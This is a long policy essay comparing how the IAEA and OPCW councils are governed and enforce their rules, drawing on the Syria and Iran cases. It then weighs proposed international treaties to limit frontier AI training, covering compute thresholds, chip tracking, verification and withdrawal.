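The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats for about 180 member states. Under the Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. This produces thirteen seats, which mostly go to the same countries every year. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms.

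In 1956, a group of twelve states drafted an early version of this system, with 23 seats. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board, describes how developing countries feared domination by a few industrial powers. India's delegate warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. When 86 states met that autumn to approve the Statute, the twelve were reluctant to reopen their agreement, and no amendment to the Board's composition succeeded. The Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including three from a list of five powers, so none of the five could block it alone. It took effect nine months after it opened for signature.

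In 1957 the Board included 38% of the members, and it now includes about 19%. Enlarging it has been very difficult. In 1987 the United States argued that a Board of 44 would find consensus harder and put more pressure on its chair, while a group of European governments replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and would ease that pressure. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase to 43 seats, but two-thirds of the members must also accept the change. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. At the recent rate of fewer than two acceptances a year, the rest would take more than 26 years, and each new member can raise the number required.

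The change also requires 90% of those voting to approve a list that places every member in a region. Arab governments refused to have Israel in the Middle East group, and members have not adopted a list. Kazakhstan had no region for three decades, and so could not be elected, until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference. Twelve members still have no region and cannot be elected. By contrast, when China, a nuclear power, joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to add a seat for it.

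The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats and no designated members. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, regional groups nominate countries and the full Conference elects them for two years. Sixteen of the seats should, as a rule, go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Every party has the right to serve in rotation, but none has a guaranteed seat. The OPCW's own account, *Executive Council*, lists China, India and the United States as members for 2024–25 but not Russia.

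| | IAEA Board of Governors | OPCW Executive Council |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 41 |
| Who fills them | Outgoing Board designates 13; General Conference elects 22 | Regional groups propose; Conference elects all 41 |
| Votes needed on matters of substance | Majority of those voting yes or no | Two-thirds of all members, or 28 |
| Response to a breach | Call on the state to remedy it and report it to the UN | Set a deadline, recommend action to the Conference or, in grave cases, go to the UN |
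| Who can suspend a state's rights | General Conference | Conference |

The Board can also cut off nuclear assistance to a state and ask it to return materials it has received. Neither council can fine a government or order other countries to stop trading with it. For such measures they depend on the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes.

The chemical council's voting rule is much stricter than the Board's because it is based on the whole membership, so fourteen abstentions can stop the council from acting. In practice, the council has usually tried to decide by consensus.

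### Inspections on demand

For one kind of decision, the drafters of the chemical convention reversed this rule. If a government suspects another party of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any place on that party's territory, whether or not the party has declared it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the procedure:

1. The government sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, along with the information behind its suspicion.
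2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all members must vote to do so, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot take part.
4. The Director-General tells the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.
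5. The state must let them in, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.
6. The inspectors report to all parties, and the council considers whether the accused broke the treaty or the accuser abused it.

The accused state's allies therefore need 31 of the 41 votes to block an inspection, whereas 14 abstentions are enough to block an ordinary decision. The WTO's reverse vote is stricter, since every member must agree to reject a ruling. But the chemical weapons rule adds a time limit, which makes it hard to gather 31 votes even for a good reason.

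According to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021), no government had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect. The OPCW had only practised them, for example at a chemical plant in Bangkok in 2011. Governments did suspect violations, however, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base in Guantánamo Bay.

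The voting rule makes a request almost impossible to block, so governments must have other reasons for their reluctance to make one. Bertha argues that this reluctance reinforces itself, because the longer the procedure goes unused, the more attention the first request will attract and the more damage an inconclusive result would do. An inspection can easily be inconclusive, because the accused state can dispute the boundary of the site and a small stock of chemicals is easy to move. A report that found nothing would help a government that had cheated. The accuser may also have to reveal how it obtained its information, and can expect to face a request in return.

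Governments also had gentler options. A state can first ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. A draft AI treaty shortens this to five, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*. In Syria, the OPCW used special missions. One was based on an agreement between the Director-General and the Syrian foreign ministry, as The Century Foundation explains, so it depended on the cooperation of the government under suspicion.

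Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes on Syria. The argument looks stronger in hindsight, because Syria had declared 26 sites and the OPCW later had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved, any of which a challenge inspection could have targeted. It is less clear that Syria would have let the inspectors in. In 2020 the Executive Council decided that inspectors should visit two Syrian sites, and more than six months later the government had still not admitted them.

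### Syria: from the council to the full membership

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. The United States threatened to strike, then made a deal with Russia, Syria's ally. Under the deal, Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention at once and give up its weapons, and the two powers, the OPCW and the UN would see to their destruction. Within a month of the attack, Syria had joined and declared a stockpile. A joint OPCW–UN mission finished its work a year later. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria had declared.

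Reports of chlorine gas attacks in Syria began in 2014. Syria did not have to declare chlorine, which has many ordinary uses, but the treaty bans the use of any chemical as a weapon. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish that an attack had taken place but had no authority to say who was responsible. The Security Council therefore set up a joint UN–OPCW team in 2015 to assign blame. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, counts ten incidents that the team investigated. The team held the Syrian government responsible for four of them and the Islamic State group for two. In October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

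The OPCW's Executive Council could not fill the gap. In November 2016 it had condemned Syria with exactly the 28 votes it needed. After another sarin attack in April 2017, the council voted down a Russian and Iranian proposal for a new inquiry. Western diplomats saw the proposal as an attempt to derail the existing investigations. The narrow 2016 vote had shown that a Western proposal could also struggle to pass.

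Britain and its allies turned to the full membership. A third of the parties can call a special session of the Conference. If the Conference can't reach consensus, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of those voting. In June 2018 it gave the OPCW the power to say who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian government was responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. In July the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria ignored the deadline, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office, the first such penalty in the OPCW's history.

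| Decision | Body | For and against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn Syria, November 2016 | Council | 28–4 | 28 |
| Power to assign blame, June 2018 | Conference | 82–24 | 71 |
| Ninety-day deadline, July 2020 | Council | 29–3 | 28 |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | Conference | 87–15 | 68 |

The Conference is almost five times the size of the council, but it could decide more easily because its voting rule does not count abstentions. Thirty-four states abstained in 2021 without affecting the result. If the Conference had needed two-thirds of all 193 parties, as the council needs two-thirds of all its members, the threshold would have been 129 votes, and both of its decisions would have failed by a wide margin.

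Deciding by vote left some states opposed to the outcome. Russia called the attribution team illegitimate and objected to paying for it, and Iran and Syria also opposed the OPCW's budget. The votes did not make the Syrian government cooperate. In November 2023 the Conference went further and asked states to prevent the transfer to Syria of toxic chemicals and the equipment to make them, as the French delegate told the Security Council (United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). Russia's delegate maintained that Syria had fully met its obligations.

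The fall of President Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 gave inspectors access to places that had been closed to them. Over the following year they visited 23 sites, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 they announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

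The Conference had asked the Executive Council to review the suspension, and on 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by consensus. It also approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The council had struggled to gather 28 or 29 votes against Syria in the past, but it could agree without a vote once Syria and its critics wanted the same thing.

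Syria remained bound by the convention throughout its suspension because the OPCW cannot expel a member. This helped when the government changed, since the new one inherited the duties to declare and destroy the weapons and to let inspectors look for them, with no need for a new treaty.

### Iran: a deal among seven states

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The Iranian case began in the IAEA's Board, moved to a small group and then returned to the Board. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Security Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused.

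Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States then negotiated with Iran, with the EU coordinating, and reached a deal in July 2015. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% or so needed for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, it would get relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, and the IAEA became responsible for checking that Iran kept to the limits.

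The six powers also had to decide how the UN sanctions could return if Iran cheated. Normally, the Security Council would have had to vote for new sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions instead returned automatically unless, within 30 days of a complaint from a party to the deal, the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could therefore guarantee the sanctions' return by vetoing that resolution.

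This "snapback" clause protected the other parties against Iranian violations, but not against one of their own members leaving. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. When American officials tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognise their right to do so because the United States had left the deal. In 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access that the deal had given inspectors. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

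On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing its failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause. The table shows the votes that followed.

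| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board: find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council: keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council: delay their return by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA Board: demand information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

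The sanctions on Iran returned late on 27 September 2025, New York time. As the clause's drafters had intended, Russia and China could not veto their return. But Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Russia, China and Iran argue the European governments' use of the clause has no legal effect. A reverse vote can settle what the law says, but each government still decides whether to enforce the sanctions at its own ports and banks.

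The Board's simple majority rule also mattered, because none of its three resolutions in the table would have passed under the OPCW council's rule, which would require 24 votes in a body of 35. The September 2026 resolution received 23 votes, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*).

This was the Board's first report on Iran to the Security Council in twenty years. The 2006 report led to sanctions because the Council's permanent members were willing to allow them. Russia and China now oppose the Board's decision, so further action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had the same powers both times, but the outcome depended on the Council's five permanent members.

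The Iranian government also disputes the Board's neutrality. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi pointed out that the 2025 attacks came less than a day after the non-compliance finding, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for attacks. There is no evidence that the Board meant to provide cover, and its complaint about undeclared sites was years old. But a government that expects an air strike to follow a critical resolution has less reason to tell inspectors where its nuclear material is.

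### The bargain and the right to inspect

In both disputes, a small group negotiated the deal. Only the United States could withdraw its threat to strike Syria, and Russia had the influence to make Assad accept the terms. Only the United States and the EU could lift their own sanctions on Iran. Including many more governments in the talks would not have improved either deal much, and the Syrian one had to be reached quickly.

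The small groups could not have carried out these deals alone. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a country, and that came mainly from treaties with wide membership. American and Russian officials could promise that Syria would disarm, but the convention obliged Syria to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. A false declaration was then itself a breach, which gave the OPCW's specialists specific claims to check. In Iran, the extra inspections in the 2015 deal lasted less than three years after the American exit. The safeguards agreement was still in force, and the Board based its 2025 finding on it.

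Both organisations share their regular costs among their members on a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote. The United States or the EU could easily have paid the OPCW's 2020 budget of about €71 million alone, but inspectors paid by one power would have been easier to dismiss as its agents. Staff of both organisations must refuse instructions from any government, and the rules call for recruiting them from as many regions as possible.

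That legitimacy has not persuaded Russia, China and Iran, which call the IAEA Board's decisions political. Russia said much the same about the OPCW's attribution team. Legitimacy probably matters more to governments that have not taken a side. Eighty-two states were willing to let the OPCW assign blame in Syria, and fewer would probably have accepted the conclusions of American intelligence.

However, a legal right to inspect does not by itself give inspectors access to a bombed facility. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that safe access to the damaged sites is "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Inspectors may therefore regain access only through another small negotiation, probably between Iran and the United States, and the IAEA would then again have to verify compliance.

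### How a chemical company comes under a treaty between states

Most of the plants that OPCW inspectors visit today belong to private companies, and the chemical convention applies to them through national law. Each party must pass laws that apply the convention on its territory and set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. Companies report to their own government, which combines their reports into an annual declaration. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared plants.

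A company's obligations depend on which chemicals it makes and how much. The treaty sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Bertha gives these thresholds for declaring a plant:

| What the plant makes | Annual output that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with almost no peaceful use | 100 grams |
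| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that can serve as weapons | 30 tonnes |
| Certain organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes in smaller quantities. Governments must declare production of these chemicals, and the convention restricts exports of them to countries outside it. The export restriction resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but it now puts little pressure on countries to join because only four remain outside the convention.

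In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles the process. If another country asks the United States to clarify a suspicion, the bureau can request information in writing from any person or plant that the regulations cover (Code of Federal Regulations (2011)). An American host team accompanies visiting OPCW inspectors. The company briefs them on its plant and activities for at most three hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the inspectors must follow American safety rules. The company has no seat or vote at the OPCW, and if it refuses to cooperate, it answers to an American court.

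Chemical companies have largely accepted OPCW inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that the OPCW had carried out 524 industry inspections by February 2004, apparently without serious trouble. The convention requires inspectors to use the least intrusive methods that are effective and to protect confidential business information. Governments with large chemical industries also hold many seats on the Executive Council, so they can object if inspections become too burdensome for their companies.

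The thresholds leave gaps in routine inspections, which follow declarations based on lists and tonnages. These inspections do not cover chlorine, for example, although Syria broke the treaty by using it as a weapon. The OPCW also inspects only a limited number of the plants that make unlisted chemicals, although many are small and flexible enough to switch products easily. Bertha wants more inspections of these plants, especially as they spread in developing countries. With about 100 inspectors, the OPCW would have to choose its targets carefully.

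Lists also go out of date. In 2018 an attacker in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. Chemists had known about this family of chemicals for decades, but the OPCW's members only agreed to add it in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. A similar system could cover AI companies, with governments declaring large data centres or training runs above a threshold of computing power, but regulators would need to revise the thresholds for frontier models much faster.

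## Draft treaties for frontier AI governed by a small council

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would declare large data centres and training runs to inspectors. Its fifteen articles, each with a commentary, borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Parties would have to prevent its development on their territory until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades, but people could keep using existing models. Scher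 and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint a Director-General, whom it could recall. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, oversee training runs and classify research as permitted or restricted. The other parties would have obligations but no vote, though the Council could invite some of them to its discussions. The treaty itself would name the Council's first members, whereas members of the IAEA and the OPCW elect most or all of the states on their councils.

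Both members would have to agree to any new step, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, unmonitored chips or research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it.

The draft has no separate procedure for admitting members to the Council. Adding a seat would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment, and amendments take effect when the Council's members agree. The United States and China would therefore both have to accept any new member, which would then have its own veto. The two countries could use the same procedure to rewrite every other party's obligations. Those parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote a proposal down. Under the ozone treaty, either bloc of countries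 can vote down an adjustment to the treaty's limits.

Council members would pay the whole regular budget, in shares they set themselves. This would spare poorer countries the cost and avoid disputes over unpaid dues. It would also be hard to dismiss inspectors paid by two rivals as agents of one side, though a third country might well see them as serving both.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small council. First, the treaty can respond faster to new technology if fewer governments must approve each change. Second, most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so no agreement would work without them. Other powerful states would join only if the treaty suited their interests, and they would have to negotiate for a seat. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand to states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

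The first reason depends on two governments being able to agree faster than five or ten. That is plausible when their aims are similar, but the United States and China would be policing each other. The second reason is a good argument for including those two countries, but not for excluding everyone else.

### What sixteen chips can do

The draft's main limits are on the number of computing operations used in training, the process that creates a model. Parties would have to prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to give written approval at the site, and either could refuse. A French university training a model in this range would need American and Chinese approval unless the technical body had exempted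 that kind of work. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

The upper limit on computing is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about three times as much, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a level ten times higher.

A separate limit would bar anyone from keeping more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, outside declared and monitored sites. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

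An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so sixteen can perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. An owner who stayed within the hardware limit could therefore pass the lower training limit of 10²² operations unobserved in 625,000 seconds, or just over a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

The same arithmetic gives the number of chips needed to reach a limit within ninety days. The last column uses estimates from Scher and colleagues.

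| Training limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Chance of finding a site of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 12,900 | Intelligence services probably could |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,290 | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ | About 130 | Fairly low |
| 10²² | 2 | Almost none |

The choice of limit determines how many countries inspectors must cover. A small group of governments could probably check a limit of 10²⁶ by watching very large data centres. But a company or university with little more than a hundred chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within three months.

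Scher and colleagues accept this difficulty because a higher limit would soon stop working. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient, but some progress would probably continue in secret or by accident.

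Any such progress would make deadlock in the Council harmful. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would also make the limits hard to tighten. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate for two years while the Council disagreed, sixteen chips could produce a model in about eighty days that would previously have taken them two years. The Director-General's emergency powers would postpone the problem by only thirty days.

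### Small owners in every country

Satellites can find the largest data centres from their size, heat and power lines. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car, and fit in a back room. A government would need sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews with suppliers and technicians to find a cluster this small. It might also offer to buy chips, or have police pose as smugglers. Foreign inspectors could check some of this work but could not replace a country's police and courts.

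A country that did this badly would attract people with something to hide. Suppose 25 owners each kept 16 chips and found a way to train one model together over the internet. Their 400 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The draft would make this illegal by treating chips that work together as a single cluster. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites, but neither rule would help inspectors who did not know the chips existed.

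The draft's timetable shows how hard this would be. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the hardware limit and move it to a declared site. But according to an appendix, authorities would probably need 100 days to find all clusters of more than 100 chips and two years to find the smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 90 chips could complete five prohibited training runs in those two years. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s had already reached China illegally.

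The United States and China could not do this work alone. The UN panel estimates that they have 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would slow frontier development a great deal. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A country with only 10,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in 28 hours. The panel's figures also leave out the small clusters that would be hardest to find.

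Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The treaty would apply to companies through national law, as with chemical plants. Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The US government could take private chips for public use if it paid compensation.

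American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and place auditors inside some organisations. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff between them, so this is more practical than it sounds, but it would be a big intrusion for people who had broken no law. The treaty would protect whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum and voiding contract terms that stopped them from reporting violations.

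### The countries that make the chips

The draft would be easier to enforce for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies, most of them South Korean, make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore track most new chips from production to a declared data centre.

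None of those governments would have a seat on the Council at first, yet they would accept some of the treaty's heaviest obligations. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could limit total annual production. Both Council members would have to approve sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, so ASML could ship a machine to Japan only if officials in Washington and Beijing agreed.

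The Dutch and South Korean governments could respond by refusing to join until they had a vote. This would be a strong threat, because members could not track much of the supply chain if the treaty excluded either country. They are the most obvious candidates for the extra seats that the draft leaves open. But each new member could also block decisions, so the Council would lose some of the speed that justified its small size.

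Taiwan is a harder case because China claims it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwanese officials used a similar workaround in June 2026, when they endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, in a separate statement. The AI draft would require much more of Taiwan, since it would give the Chinese government a veto over rules for Taiwan's most important industry.

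### Inspecting a council member

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they left out its rules that an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it and that the accused cannot take part in the vote. Their draft requires the consent of every Council member, even one accused of a violation. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of its own territory. Any other party would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if both countries agreed to send them.

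Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would not solve this problem, because taking away the accused's vote in a council of two would leave the accuser to decide alone. The convention's council has 41 members, so the others can judge a dispute between two of them. Adding members to the AI council would help, particularly if some were close to neither government.

The draft relies on other checks instead. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, so challenge inspections would matter mainly for hidden sites. Each of the two governments would also verify compliance itself with satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. American and Soviet officials used similar methods to verify the missile treaties of the 1970s. These methods would probably work for big data centres but would be much less useful for a cluster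 of a few hundred chips inside a military base.

The Council would also formally decide whether a party had broken the treaty, so neither of its two members could be found in violation without its own consent. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that another country was building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, and the Council would review them afterwards.

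Such a threat may deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine anyone bombing data centres in China or the United States. It could also make governments more secretive about where their chips are, as the threat of air strikes may have made Iran more secretive about its nuclear material.

### An agency of allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI. He starts from the opposite assumption about China and thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because the two powers distrust each other, Chinese officials object to American chip controls, and Western governments fear espionage.

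A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. A country could regain access by bringing its rules up to standard. Advanced chips go out of date quickly, so a country relying on a stockpile would soon fall behind. Only the few governments that control the supply chain would need to join, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

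Tracking chips would also be simpler than under the Institute's draft. Belfield suggests starting a register with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, and later auditing it at random. A chip's reply to a coded signal could also show roughly where the chip is, because a reply from farther away takes longer to arrive.

Belfield's proposals target training runs of about 10²⁶ operations, which sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to complete, so regulators would not have to search back rooms for small groups of chips. He estimates that they would have to deal with only five to ten of the world's largest companies. A company that broke the rules could lose permission to accumulate the chips it needed. Belfield says his proposals would be much less convincing if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge data centres unnecessary.

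He acknowledges that Chinese officials would see the scheme as hostile and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Denying chips would also encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. In his view, the scheme would be less harsh than export controls that cut China off, because a certified country could buy chips again. But it would not stop Chinese developers from training models on chips they already had or made at home, and the Agency could not inspect them.

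Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier models together. He considers decisions by consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by money. He says all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide after consulting its partners, who could leave if they disagreed. The countries that supply the chips would have more influence than in a US–China council, but only because they could threaten to stop supplying them.

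### When a limit ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments should decide when to relax a limit on training. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement, and that a few countries outside it could still develop advanced AI, but much more slowly. He also assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

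He surveyed major treaties on arms and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its aim, but most set out how a single member could leave. The United States used such a clause to leave a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea invoked one when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year.

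Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose tests for when development could safely resume, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the tests, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Finke |
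|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, jointly | The United States and its allies | All parties, or a subset they choose |
| Countries outside | No AI chips or chip-making tools; force as a last resort | No large orders of advanced chips until certified | Pressure to join |
| Companies | National bans, monitored chips and research limits | Access to chips depends on obeying national rules | Same kind of training limit, until the agreed tests are met |
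| Leaving | 12 months' notice and the surrender of covered chips and chip-making tools | Likely loss of access to new chips | Four months' notice |

Under the Institute's draft, the limit stays in place if there is no agreement, whereas under Finke's plan it could expire. If NATO's 32 members and China each independently had a 95% chance of supporting an extension, all 33 would do so only 18% of the time. Finke anticipates this problem and suggests that a chosen subset of parties could decide for everyone, which would bring back a small council.

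Finke warns that a fixed end date could also let developers who expected the agreement to lapse prepare for a rush while they waited, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. If the limits depended on safety tests instead, companies would work hard to meet the letter of the tests, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents to make AI look dangerous.

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would prefer a treaty without a withdrawal clause. International law generally does not let a state leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But a government that wanted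 to leave might break the treaty instead.

During the longer, twelve-month notice period in the Institute's draft, a departing country would have to give up its covered chips and chip-making machinery or destroy them under supervision. This requirement matters more than the length of notice, because a country that kept 10,000 H100s could pass the prohibited level little more than a day after leaving. But it would be hard to make the United States or China hand over its chips, and if either left, the Council would have only one member.

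Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each power could install switches that could permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. The two could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either power withdrew from the agreement. Those countries would have a great deal of influence over the agreement, even without a vote on the Council.

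### Political will

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that American and Chinese leaders were not worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. They concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race carries a greater risk of such abuse. They outline a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, moves on to secure communication channels and confidential reports on powerful systems, and adds limits later. The channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early step on this route, but neither is committed to the rest.

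Belfield expects his proposed institutions to take years or decades to set up. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Finke says that efforts towards an agreement are at a very early stage, and that a survey of American and Chinese experts would probably find no clear majority view on the risks or the remedies. He also points to a discussion in early 2026 in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

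Delay would also make verification harder. The Institute's draft mainly restricts training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. If the UN panel is right that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, that size has grown five to sixteen times since then. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do substantial AI research, inspectors must also monitor how people use it, and they don't know how hard that would be.
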